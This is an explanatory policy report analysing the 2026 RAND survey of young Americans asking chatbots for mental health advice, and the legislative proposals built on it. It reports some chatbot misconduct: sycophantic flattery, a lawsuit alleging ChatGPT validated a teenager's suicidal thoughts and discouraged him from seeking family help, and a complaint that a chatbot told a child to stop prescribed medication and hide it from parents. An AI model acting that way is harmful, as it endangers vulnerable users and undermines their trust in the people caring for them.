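# Calls for Chatbot Safety Rules after the 2026 RAND Study of Teen Mental Health Use

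## What the RAND survey found and how far it supports a case for rules

On 1 June 2026 the journal *JAMA Pediatrics* published a national survey of young Americans' use of AI chatbots for mental health advice. Researchers at RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, led the survey with colleagues at Harvard Medical School and other institutions. They estimated that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21, about 8.2 million, had asked for such advice at least once, up from 13.1% in the team's previous survey. Within about a month, calls for binding rules that drew on the finding had come from Caroline Figueroa in the online magazine Tech Policy Press and from the head of the American Medical Association, and had appeared in a RAND commentary in the health news outlet STAT.

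The 19.2% figure is a prevalence, the share of a population that reports some behaviour. How strongly it supports a case for rules depends on what the survey question covered and whether the rise from 13.1% reflects a real increase.

### Three kinds of chatbot, and why young people turn to them

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system built for any topic. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are the best known. A companion chatbot can meet a user's social or emotional needs, for instance by playing a friend or a fictional character, as those on Character.AI do. A purpose-built mental health chatbot, such as Woebot, is designed and marketed for psychological support or treatment.

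Real products do not always fit into one category. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a study of American adults, lists the apps Replika and Woebot among products marketed for mental health support. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, gives Replika as an example of a companion. It adds that a teenager can also use ChatGPT as a companion, whatever its makers intended.

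Researchers usually explain teenagers' use of chatbots for mental health advice by pointing to untreated depression. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US federal agency, tracks depression in a yearly household survey. SAMHSA's *Major Depressive Episode or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025) defines a major depressive episode in adolescents as two weeks or more of feeling depressed or losing interest in daily activities for most of the day, nearly every day, along with further problems such as poor sleep, low energy or recurrent thoughts of death. The first RAND paper on chatbots, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), cites the 2023 edition of the survey, in which 18% of those aged 12 to 17 had such an episode in the past year and 40% of that group received no mental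 health care.

Newer figures show that depression among adolescents has become less common, while the treatment gap has stayed about the same. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that the rate of depression fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024. SAMHSA (2026) released the 2025 results in July, and AMJ's *Youth Substance Use Declines in National Survey* reports that 57.7% of depressed adolescents got treatment, which leaves about 42% without it.

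McBain, Bozick and colleagues suggest that chatbots appeal to someone in that position because they are low-cost, immediate and feel private, though they did not ask respondents for their reasons. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School, who worked on both surveys, says that a chatbot is patient and available at any hour without an appointment, while the country has an acute shortage of child psychiatrists. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* summarises research by the health data company Surgo Health and a suicide-prevention charity, which also found that young people turned to general-purpose chatbots especially when they faced barriers to care.

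### The November 2025 survey

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, 58.4% of the 1,727 invited. All belonged to a standing panel that RAND recruits from random samples of US addresses; the press release calls it the American Youth Panel. Respondents answered online, in English, for a small payment, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the US population by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and region.

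The questionnaire first listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Snap's My AI, Character.AI and Meta AI as examples of AI chatbots. The researchers then asked those who had used any chatbot whether they had ever sought advice from one about their mental health, specifically when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The researchers chose these words so that a 12-year-old would understand them, and did not ask about any diagnosis.

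"Mental health advice" is a wide category in the RAND survey. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Both he and someone who had told a chatbot about wanting to die could truthfully have answered yes to the RAND question, and the data do not distinguish between them. The researchers also did not ask which chatbot people used, so nobody can divide the 8.2 million between general-purpose and companion products.

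Among respondents who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 42.8% did so at least monthly, including 10.8% who did so weekly and 5.8% who did so daily or almost daily. Most (91.7%) found the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told no one that they used a chatbot for this purpose.

These three results are less precise than the headline figure of 19.2% because they come only from the users, about 190 people. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of respondents. For the headline figure, with n at 1,009, the margin is 2.4 points, so the true figure plausibly lies between 17% and 22%. With n near 190, the margin is about 7 points, which gives a range of 56% to 70% for the share who told no one and 36% to 50% for the share of monthly users. Weighting widens all of these ranges somewhat.

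Only a quarter of users in the RAND survey chose "very helpful", while two-thirds chose "somewhat". Two of the three possible answers counted as helpful, and none was neutral. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) gave pupils in England the option "neither helpful nor unhelpful" in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*. Of the users, 31.4% chose it and only 55.9% called the support helpful. McBain, Cantor and colleagues add that high ratings may reflect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users whatever the merits. Ratings also don't measure whether the advice did any good.

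The figures on telling others are also hard to interpret on their own. Among users, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. McBain, Cantor and colleagues reasonably worry that clinicians may therefore never learn of inaccurate advice their patients have received. But the survey did not ask why people kept quiet. Someone who once asked a chatbot how to calm down before an exam may not have thought it worth mentioning. The researchers also know of no comparable study of how many young people tell their parents about help from a human professional.

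The researchers also estimated how the odds of having sought advice from a chatbot differed between groups, holding other characteristics constant. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Of respondents who had talked with a physician about their mental health in the past six months, 27.7% had also asked a chatbot, which is odds of 0.38. The published figures imply about 17% for everyone else, or odds of 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore about 1.9, almost the same as the adjusted estimate of 1.89 (95% interval 1.18 to 3.03). In terms of probability, the first group was about 1.6 times as likely to have asked a chatbot, not 1.9 times. Women and girls had 2.10 times the odds of men and boys (1.36 to 3.23). Compared with ages 12 to 14, the odds were 2.84 times as high at 15 to 17 (1.53 to 5.28) and 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 (1.98 to 6.74).

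Findings about subgroups of users are much less reliable. Black users had 5.45 times the odds of White users of seeking advice monthly or more often, a result that some news reports picked up. But the analysis included only 16 Black users, and the confidence interval runs from 1.44 to 20.66. In the earlier survey, Black respondents were markedly less likely than White respondents to find the advice helpful. The researchers could not estimate that difference in the later survey because all 16 Black users gave the same answer. Neither racial difference is a sound basis for rules.

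### How much use grew

The rise from 13.1% to 19.2% is 6.1 percentage points, a relative increase of 47%. Published accounts give other figures. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports "more than 40%", which is correct but cautious. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) confuses percentage points with percent and reports "a 6.1% increase". Powell gives 60 percent, presumably by comparing rounded fractions, since one in five (20%) is 60% larger than one in eight (12.5%).

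Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 13.1% (1,058 respondents) to 19.2% (1,009 respondents). If both surveys are treated as simple random samples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 9 points. The real interval is wider because only 147 people aged 18 to 21 represented 37% of the population in the earlier sample. Calculating the error separately for adults and minors widens the interval to about 2.4 to 9.8 points. That still excludes zero, but the relative increase could be as little as 15% or well over 80%.

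The two surveys were also closer together in time than the published accounts suggest. McBain, Cantor and colleagues date the earlier one to 2024 and describe the rise as happening over one year. But the earlier paper reports fieldwork in February and March 2025, and Okechukwu and colleagues use the same dates. That is eight or nine months before the November 2025 survey, so any growth was faster than the headline implies.

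Other differences between the surveys could have inflated the increase. The earlier question asked about using generative AI for "advice or help" when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The later one added "stressed", which may be the most common of the four feelings among students. The later questionnaire also named five products instead of three, and Character.AI was one of the additions. The earlier survey drew partly on a second panel, run by the polling company Ipsos. McBain, Cantor and colleagues acknowledge the "slightly different wording" but do not estimate its effect, which cannot be calculated from the published data. The later sample represents a slightly older population, but giving it the earlier age mix would lower the 19.2% by only about 0.3 percentage points.

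Set side by side, the two papers also show where the growth was. The rows marked "derived" follow from the published figures by arithmetic.

| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ever sought advice, ages 12–21 | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Ages 18–21 | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Ages 12–17 (derived) | about 8% | about 16% |
| Users who sought advice at least monthly | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| At least monthly, as a share of everyone aged 12–21 (derived) | 8.6% | 8.2% |
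| Less than monthly, as a share of everyone aged 12–21 (derived) | 4.5% | 11.0% |

The share about doubled among minors, while the change among adults aged 18 to 21 was well within the margin of error. The unweighted share of minors also rose, from 80 of 908 in the earlier survey, according to McBain and colleagues' published breakdown, to 106 of 677 in the later one. This increase is a better argument for attention to minors than the headline is, although young adults remain the heavier users and a rule for minors alone would not cover them.

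The lower rows weaken the case that the trend shows growing reliance. Regular users, those who sought advice at least monthly, made up about 8.6% of all young people in early 2025 and 8.2% in November, or around 3.5 million people in both surveys. The margin on the difference is some 2.4 points, so the data are consistent with a modest rise or a modest fall, but they show no sign of a surge. Nearly all the measured growth came from people who had sought advice but rarely did so again, or who had only just started.

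There are at least two possible explanations for that. "Ever used" counts everyone who has ever asked a chatbot, even once, so the total rises as the technology spreads even if few people form a habit. Adding "stressed" to the question would also tend to bring in light users, such as students nervous about an exam, more than people who confide in a chatbot every week. A third survey with the November wording would help to distinguish between these explanations.

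### Why other surveys give other figures

Estimates of the share of young people who use chatbots for mental health range from under 3% to well over half. Much of the difference comes from the ages surveyed and how the questions were worded.

The Pew Research Center's figure is fairly close to RAND's, although it looks the furthest from it among the national surveys of the same season. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 12% had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Given that age range, the right comparison is RAND's figure of about 16% for minors. The margins of error are 3.3 points for Pew and nearly 3 for RAND, so the two figures are statistically hard to tell apart. Pew also asked about "emotional support or advice", a phrase that a teenager worrying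 about a test might not apply to himself. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that Surgo Health also found 12%, among 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 surveyed in October and November 2025.

Common Sense Media's 72%, which often turns up in the same arguments, is the share of teenagers who had used AI companions for any purpose, not just for mental health. The survey, conducted in April and May 2025, asked 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", a definition quoted in Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Chatting about one's day, role-playing with a character from a favourite show and using ChatGPT as a companion all counted. The result was high enough that Robb, who co-wrote the report, wondered in an interview with Education Week (2025) whether some teenagers had confused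 companions with the general-purpose systems behind them, though he thought the true number was still large. Because 72% is not an estimate of mental health use, it cannot be combined with 19.2% to show a trend.

Newer surveys mostly report higher figures. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, surveyed in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all children surveyed. Children could answer yes without being distressed or asking for advice, and the survey's definition of AI covered far more than chatbots. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 21% of 39,761 Ontario pupils in grades 4 to 12, surveyed between May 2025 and March 2026, had turned to a chatbot for help with feelings or for advice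 about relationships. The Jed Foundation (2026) reports that nearly three in five of more than 5,500 US students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. That question may also count AI use that had nothing to do with those feelings, and the students attended schools enrolled in the charity's own programmes, so they do not represent the country.

The lowest estimate comes from England. Okechukwu and colleagues analysed answers that 24,132 secondary pupils, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, gave between February and May 2025. Only 2.7% had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year. RAND's figure for American minors at about that time was 8%, but it included any use ever. The question was also framed differently. Most surveys cover what people do with AI and include emotional support as one use among several, whereas Okechukwu and colleagues asked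 where pupils had gone for mental health support and listed chatbots alongside helplines, school staff and clinics. A pupil who had vented to ChatGPT one evening would have been counted only if they thought of that as accessing support. Okechukwu and colleagues say this framing may have lowered their estimate.

Legislators could reasonably state in a bill's preamble that, as of late 2025, roughly one in eight to one in six American teenagers under 18 had asked a chatbot for help with how they felt, and that the share was higher among young adults. Fewer use a chatbot in anything like the way they would approach a counsellor, and no survey has measured well how many do.

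### From prevalence to a case for rules

The number of people a rule would affect depends on the rule. A duty to respond properly to a user who mentions suicide matters to anyone who might ever do so, including someone who opens the app once, so the relevant population is the full 8.2 million. A rule against fostering dependence concerns people who keep coming back, which means about 3.5 million monthly users, or perhaps half a million who ask daily or almost daily, though that last figure is based on only about a dozen respondents.

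The number of users does not show how many were harmed. McBain, Cantor and colleagues state that they did not try to assess the quality of what the chatbots told people, and they did not follow users over time to see how they fared. If one user in a thousand came to serious harm that a better-designed chatbot would have prevented, that would be 8,200 young people. At one in a hundred thousand, it would be 82. The survey is consistent with either rate, and also with chatbots preventing harm on balance.

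Several newer studies do measure distress, and they all link it to this kind of use. In Ontario, 57.7% of pupils who sought emotional support from AI met the study's criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of other pupils. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, schoolwork use and pupils' sense of mattering to others, these problems were still 26% more prevalent among the users. The Jed Foundation found more loneliness and more past suicidal thoughts and behaviours among users. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never.

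None of this shows whether distress or chatbot use came first. Unhappy people look for help, so they are likely to be overrepresented among users of any source of support. RAND respondents who had talked with a physician were also more likely than others to have asked a chatbot, but that doesn't mean physicians cause distress. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the Ontario analysis, reads the association as a possible sign that a young person needs more human support. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest the link may run both ways, with struggling children seeking out AI and the use then possibly making things worse. If further research confirms this, it would strengthen the case for rules more than any prevalence figure.

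Both sides of the debate over chatbot rules cite the treatment gap, and both overstate how many users have no other help. One side argues that chatbots need rules because desperate people rely on them, and the other that chatbots should be left alone because those people have nothing else. If 15.4% of adolescents have a major depressive episode in a year and about four in ten of those go untreated, then untreated depression affects 6% or 7% of the age group. About 16% of minors had asked a chatbot for advice, so even if every untreated adolescent were among them, they would make up less than half of that group. In England, 92.1% of pupils who had used AI for support had also had some other kind, from friends and family to formal services. The remaining 52 out of 662 had only the chatbot. Little is known about them from surveys so far, but they may well be the people for whom a chatbot's answer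 matters most, and who would lose most if a rule led companies to shut the conversation down.

Evidence that many young people use chatbots for mental health is not enough to show that rules are needed. Researchers also need to find out how each chatbot replies to users in different degrees of trouble, which a survey of users cannot do. They need to follow the same young people over time, or randomly vary which version of a chatbot they get, to learn whether using it leaves them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. Supporting a particular rule also requires some evidence that it changes the outcome, including evidence about what users do instead when a chatbot declines to talk.

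Legislators can justify some rules before all the evidence is in. How much evidence a rule needs depends on how much harm it would do if the concern behind it proved unfounded. Requiring companies to test their chatbots and publish the results would take nothing away from teenagers who find them useful. Barring minors from chatbots would take away something most users say is at least somewhat helpful, so it would need far stronger evidence of harm than anyone has yet produced. Yu told Powell that AI companies had promised guardrails but that empirical evidence of whether they were keeping those promises was lacking. With 8.2 million users, that is a good reason to require companies to supply the evidence. The RAND paper does not recommend any law. It calls on policymakers to understand the role chatbots now play, and on parents and clinicians to start asking young people about it.

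## What the commentators asked lawmakers to do

The RAND paper recommends no law, so the writers who used it to argue for one had to add their own premises. Because those premises differ, the writers want different rules. A legislator can accept that 19.2% of young people have asked a chatbot for mental health advice and still reject all of these arguments.

The three commentaries that drew on the survey in June and early July all describe the 19.2% as people who use chatbots this way now, although the figure includes everyone who had ever done so.

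### From the survey to a case for rules

In *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond*, Figueroa (2026) bases her argument on emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a chatbot that displaces other people or is hard to give up. She is a medical doctor who has spent over a decade developing technology for young people's mental health. She says many teenagers now take personal questions to a chatbot first, often instead of a parent, friend or therapist. Companies design most major chatbots to hold users' attention for as long as possible, often through flattery and agreement. Earlier technologies were less likely to replace relationships because they could not talk back so persuasively.

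She says lawmakers concentrate on acute harms such as sexual content and encouragement of suicide. She cites the GUARD Act, a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, which the Judiciary Committee had recently approved unanimously. She concludes that dependence deserves equal attention, and that the law should change how chatbots behave instead of barring teenagers from using them.

Most of this depends on the claim that teenagers use chatbots instead of turning to people. The RAND researchers did not ask about that, so their survey cannot support it. Figueroa's evidence comes from her own interviews with teenagers. A 15-year-old boy told her that without ChatGPT he would probably have asked his mother, or perhaps a professional. That is a clear case of substitution, but it concerned health symptoms rather than his feelings. Other teenagers told her that AI had helped them see a friend's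 or parent's side of an argument, which kept it from escalating. Such interviews can show that substitution happens, but not how often. In the English survey, nearly all the pupils who had used AI for support also had some other kind of support, but they may still have gone to other people less often than before.

Figueroa also argues that even if the advice is good, a generation that relies on a handful of companies for emotional support is exposed to whatever those companies decide. One young person told her that if the servers shut down, "we are just out of luck." Rules against dependence would reduce that exposure but leave the same few companies in charge.

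She writes that 40% of US teenagers struggle with depression, but SAMHSA's 2024 rate for a major depressive episode was 15.4%. Anyone drafting a bill's preamble should check what the 40% figure measures before using it.

Her complaint that lawmakers neglect dependence applied more to Congress than to the states. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), the year's state chatbot laws focused overwhelmingly on emotional and relational risks, including dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. However, Hopelab, a youth wellbeing organisation where Figueroa is a fellow, points out that much of the legislation has no explicit mental health provisions. In Congress, two House Democrats proposed a month after her essay that developers should regularly assess whether their products foster emotional dependence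 (Whitford, 2026, *Tailored design, privacy rules drive latest US chatbot bill*).

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), says that young people are using chatbots for something that looks and feels like mental health support. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, published the same week as the study, he argues that adoption has outpaced safeguards and that these conversations can end in self-harm or suicide when they go wrong. He wants Congress to apply the principles health care already has for handling such risks. He accepts that well-designed tools could widen access to information, pick up early warning signs and guide people towards care. The AMA had already written to Congress in April, before the study was published.

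The comparison with medicine is useful because medicine already has regulators who review devices, systems for reporting incidents, and rules on confidentiality. It works best for products sold as therapy and for conversations about symptoms, and less well for a student who is nervous about a chemistry test, since a friend who listens to him is not practising medicine. Anyone who wants to apply medical standards therefore has to say which conversations count as care, and the 19.2% figure does not help with that.

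One of the study's authors wrote the third commentary, which appeared in STAT on 2 July. RAND's website carries the opening without a byline, under the title *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), and refers readers to STAT for the rest. The writer argues that use rose from about one in eight to about one in five in a single year, and that this should end any illusion that the problem is speculative. The conclusion that rules are needed to keep teenagers safe appears in the headline.

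The survey refutes the word "speculative" if it means that few young people use chatbots this way, but not if it means that nobody knows how much harm results. The rise also came almost entirely from people who rarely asked for advice, so it is weak support for the writer's remark that chatbots have "taken the therapist's seat".

A month earlier, in RAND's June announcement, the study's co-author Jonathan Cantor had been more cautious, asking adults to start conversations with young people about how they use these tools. Both statements relied on the same data, so the call for rules reflects a judgement about what to do under uncertainty rather than a new finding.

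### What the new rules would contain

Figueroa wants lawmakers to require chatbot designs that minimise dependence and the replacement of human relationships. She says chatbots should not sound overconfident when they give social advice, and should explicitly encourage users to turn to parents, friends, teachers or mental health professionals. She also suggests compulsory teaching in social and emotional AI literacy, so that young people learn which advice not to trust. She does not say how regulators would check compliance. They could easily check transcripts for encouragement to seek support, but they would need a way to measure dependency before they could judge whether a company had minimised the risk of it.

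Whyte addresses six demands to Congress:

1. Chatbots must make it clear at once, within the conversation, that the user is talking to a machine. They must not pose as licensed clinicians or imply that they provide equivalent care.
2. They must not diagnose or suggest conditions such as depression, recommend medication or other treatment, or act as a substitute for a professional. A tool that crosses into diagnosis or treatment must meet the standards for medical devices, including review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
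3. Any chatbot that people use for mental health support must recognise signs of crisis, refer the user immediately to resources such as a hotline, and offer a clear path to human care. Its design must reduce emotional dependence, not deepen it.
4. Tools that minors use must meet higher standards of safety, testing and transparency, and must carry no advertising in these conversations.
5. Companies must face strict limits on the data they collect and keep, let users delete conversations, and protect them against unauthorised access.
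6. Developers must track how their systems perform after launch, report serious incidents and keep evaluating the effects on users.

The second and third demands need careful drafting to work together. A chatbot has to assess a user's state of mind to some extent to recognise a crisis. A company worried about the ban on suggesting conditions might make its chatbot avoid the subject altogether, even with a user who needs to hear that weeks of low mood are a reason to see a doctor.

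Ryan McBain, the first author of the RAND study, made more technical proposals in March 2026 on a RAND podcast, *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?* He spoke before the newer survey and the July commentary came out. He had made some of the same proposals in *The New York Times* the year before.

McBain separates safety from quality. A safety rule can be fairly simple: a chatbot should never help someone attempt suicide, and should always refer a user with suicidal thoughts to 988, the national crisis line. Quality is harder because nobody knows how outcomes would compare between a person with an anxiety disorder who sees a therapist and one who relies on ChatGPT. He therefore wants a scientific body to agree on benchmarks, or standard tests, and wants them published in a form children, parents and lawmakers can understand. Federal and state governments would regularly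 audit companies against them, and a company that failed would face closer scrutiny or penalties until it improved.

McBain also proposes that software flag users who seem to be planning self-harm and that an employee review each case within a set time. The company might then contact a parent. He got the idea from the dating app Bumble, where staff step in after a user reports an offensive message. He admits the comparison is imperfect because a chatbot conversation has no second person who can report a message. For minors, he suggests using age checks to limit some information, cap time spent chatting or add safeguards.

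McBain's last proposal would require companies that advertise a mental health benefit to show in clinical trials that their product works better than having no access to care, with the FDA or a similar body reviewing the results. Whyte also wants the FDA involved, but he would apply medical standards based on what a chatbot does rather than what its maker claims in marketing. If ChatGPT told a teenager that she may be depressed, Whyte's rule would bring it closer to being regulated as a medical device. McBain's rule would not require a clinical trial, because OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a treatment for depression. The difference is important because most of the young people the debate concerns use general-purpose products.

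Other writers focus less on particular features and more on companies' incentives. In *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, published in the online magazine Fair Observer in August, Weiner (2026) agrees that safe design is the right goal. In the meantime, he wants comprehensive data privacy law and large civil penalties for injuring children, which he thinks are critical to changing business models. A company that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to look for ways around a rule on flattery, and a large enough penalty would weaken that reason. But penalties for injury require proof that the chatbot caused the injury, which is difficult when the user was already unwell.

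Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* argues for a general legal duty. Developers would have to assess foreseeable risks, put safeguards in place and watch for new harms, much as toy makers are already responsible for the safety of their toys. Such a duty can cover harms that nobody had thought of when the law passed, but a company cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough to meet it.

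### The case against bans and age checks

The fullest opposing argument came in August from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology policy think tank. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) writes that child suicides, shootings and radicalisation show a clear need for effective rules. But she objects that legislators are copying remedies from social media, such as age verification and bans, which she believes cut children off from a technology's benefits without addressing its risks. She argues that families differ and what harms one child may help another, so the law should equip parents and deal with documented harms one at a time.

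Ambrose also uses a prevalence figure, the older one in eight, which she credits to Stanford University, though it matches the first RAND survey. She draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. She argues that professionals are scarce in much of the country, and that cost and stigma keep people away from those who exist, so a free, always available chatbot could help fill the gap if people can use it safely. The RAND data do not show whether the young people Figueroa describes, who have stopped asking their mothers, outnumber those Ambrose describes, who had nobody to ask. A rule that suits one group could hurt the other.

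She proposes a "child flag", a setting that a parent switches on once per device to tell apps and websites that the user is a minor. She also supports parental controls, digital literacy, labels on paid content, research funding and protocols for conversations about suicide. She advises against age checks for all users, bans for minors, content restrictions, warning labels, mandatory time limits, bans on targeted advertising and rules against sycophancy. She also finds a broad duty of care too vague. She expects companies to withhold useful information about mental health, suicide or sexuality from minors, and possibly from everyone, to avoid lawsuits.

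Parental controls are the weakest part of this programme as a response to the RAND findings. They help only if a parent knows that the child uses a chatbot and is willing to act sensibly on it. Only about one in six users in the survey had told a trusted adult. Figueroa cites figures showing that 64% of teenagers say they use chatbots, but only 51% of parents think their teenager does. Ambrose herself opposes a bill that would have companies keep logs of children's conversations, because some young people ask chatbots about things they feel unsafe discussing at home, and some parents do not have their children's interests at heart. Such parents could misuse other controls too.

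Supporters of parental authority disagree about monitoring. In *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (2026), the America First Policy Institute asks Congress for custodial accounts that would let parents both monitor and control a child's use of AI. The institute would also require AI companies to publish regular child safety disclosures, whereas Ambrose leaves more to standards the industry develops for itself.

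Both camps cite the history of social media. Ambrose concludes that legislators act on moral panic and produce bad rules. JCOTS concludes that legislators waited too long: companies' voluntary commitments achieved little, science alone did not offer timely solutions, and a lack of public data delayed intervention. McBain told RAND that the evidence on social media and mental health is more nuanced than people suggest, and that public anger about it comes partly from the absence of good studies. His remedy is to get data early, which requires less agreement about harm than a ban does.

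JCOTS also makes the most careful case for legislating before the evidence is complete. It concedes there is little evidence that design features cause harm across the population, but recommends legislation anyway because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies hold the information researchers would need. It would protect users of all ages from extreme harms, regulate design features instead of content, require transparency, and have the legislature review each law's effects afterwards. The other proposals don't include such a review, which would matter most for untried rules.

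The table compares the four most detailed lists of proposals. A dash means the writer makes no specific demand on that point.

| | Figueroa | Whyte | McBain on the RAND podcast (March 2026) | Ambrose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Not enough by itself | Yes, clear and within the conversation | Doubts that reminders do much | Opposes relying on warning labels |
| Suicide risk | — | Recognise crises; refer to hotlines and human care | Refer to 988; staff review serious cases | Referral protocols and reporting |
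| Emotional dependence | Design duties; prompts towards human help | Design that reduces dependence | Possible time limits and safeguards for minors | Parental controls; no rules on sycophancy or time |
| Diagnosis and treatment | — | None without meeting medical-device standards | Clinical trials for products marketed for mental health | Standards equal to those for human professionals |
| Minors' access | No total ban | Higher standards | Age checks, with limits on some content | No ban; child flag instead of universal age checks |
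| Advertising and data | — | No advertising to minors; strict data limits | — | Label paid content; allow targeted advertising |
| Testing and oversight | — | Performance tracking and incident reports | Public benchmarks, audits, penalties | Research funding and industry standards |
| AI literacy | Compulsory teaching | — | Could fit into school mental health lessons | Encourage it |

None of the four commentators asks for a general ban on minors' use of chatbots, and Figueroa explicitly rejects one. She criticizes the GUARD Act for what it leaves out, but does not say whether she would accept its narrower ban on companion chatbots. Referring users at risk of suicide to human help has the widest support, including from Ambrose, who objects to most mandates.

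Ambrose reports that almost all the proposed chatbot bills would require a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine or a warning about excessive use. Of the four commentators, only Whyte expects much from the AI notice. He imagines a 15-year-old at two in the morning who does not know who or what is answering her. Figueroa, who interviews teenagers, says that most of them already understand that AI is not human. If she is right, the notice is useful mainly where a chatbot has claimed to be a person or a clinician, and a law that requires only the notice would do little about the harms that worry any of the four.

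### What lawmakers had already done

California had a chatbot law in force before any of this commentary appeared. Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), written by Senator Steve Padilla, became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of a follow-up bill, describes what SB 243 requires. A company that makes a companion chatbot available to users must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details. The company must also tell users that the chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human.

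SB 243 gives operators additional duties towards users they know are minors. Operators must give these users the AI notice in every case and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of crisis referrals they have issued.

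TechNet, a technology industry association, argued against passing anything more because SB 243 was so new. It told the committee that the legislature had no empirical record of whether the law was working, since the annual reports had not begun. That was a fair description of the evidence in mid-2026, but waiting for the reports would have helped only a little. A count of referrals does not show whether users called the hotline or benefited from receiving the number.

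Other states moved quickly in 2026. JCOTS counts almost 100 chatbot bills in over 30 states. The summary of its report gives 16 as the number of bills signed into law, but the body gives 16 as the number of states that had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July. The two counts agree only if no state passed more than one law. California's second law followed in September.

That second law is Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. According to his family's lawsuit, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking their help. The bill originated in Assembly Bill 1064, a 2025 proposal by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to bar companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom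 vetoed that bill, saying it might unintentionally ban minors from these products altogether, and promised to work on a new one that would build on SB 243.

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children. In an open letter, child safety and civil society groups objected to OpenAI writing its own regulations, and one of them, Children Now, complained of loopholes and weak enforcement. The two sponsors put the measure on hold. Much of its framework survived in SB 1119 and in a parallel Assembly bill, which covered age assurance, risk assessments, privacy and audits.

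Padilla introduced SB 1119 in February 2026, almost four months before the RAND study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted it. The Senate had voted 39 to 0 for an earlier version before the Assembly committee considered the bill on 1 July. The Assembly later approved it 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release from the bill's authors. Newsom signed it on 10 September.

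The study came out in time to influence the later stages, but the committee's staff did not cite it in their 26-page analysis a month later. They cited a report by Minnesota's attorney general for the figures that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots, with 11% using them daily. Their evidence of harm came mostly from lawsuits, news reports and a December 2025 letter in which 42 state attorneys general passed on complaints from parents. One complaint described a chatbot that told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. Cases like these can show that a product is capable of serious harm, though many are allegations that no court has tested. Legislators found them persuasive without any estimate of how often such harm occurs.

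The finished law contains much of what Whyte and McBain wanted from government, including crisis support, incident reporting and independent audits. It also restricts flattery and manipulation that foster reliance, which is close to Figueroa's main demand. But its new protections are for children. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had asked the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection to extend them to all users. The RAND survey partly supports this, since people aged 18 to 21 were the most likely to have sought advice from a chatbot.

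The White House had issued an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of that exemption.

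## Choosing which chatbots and which users a rule covers
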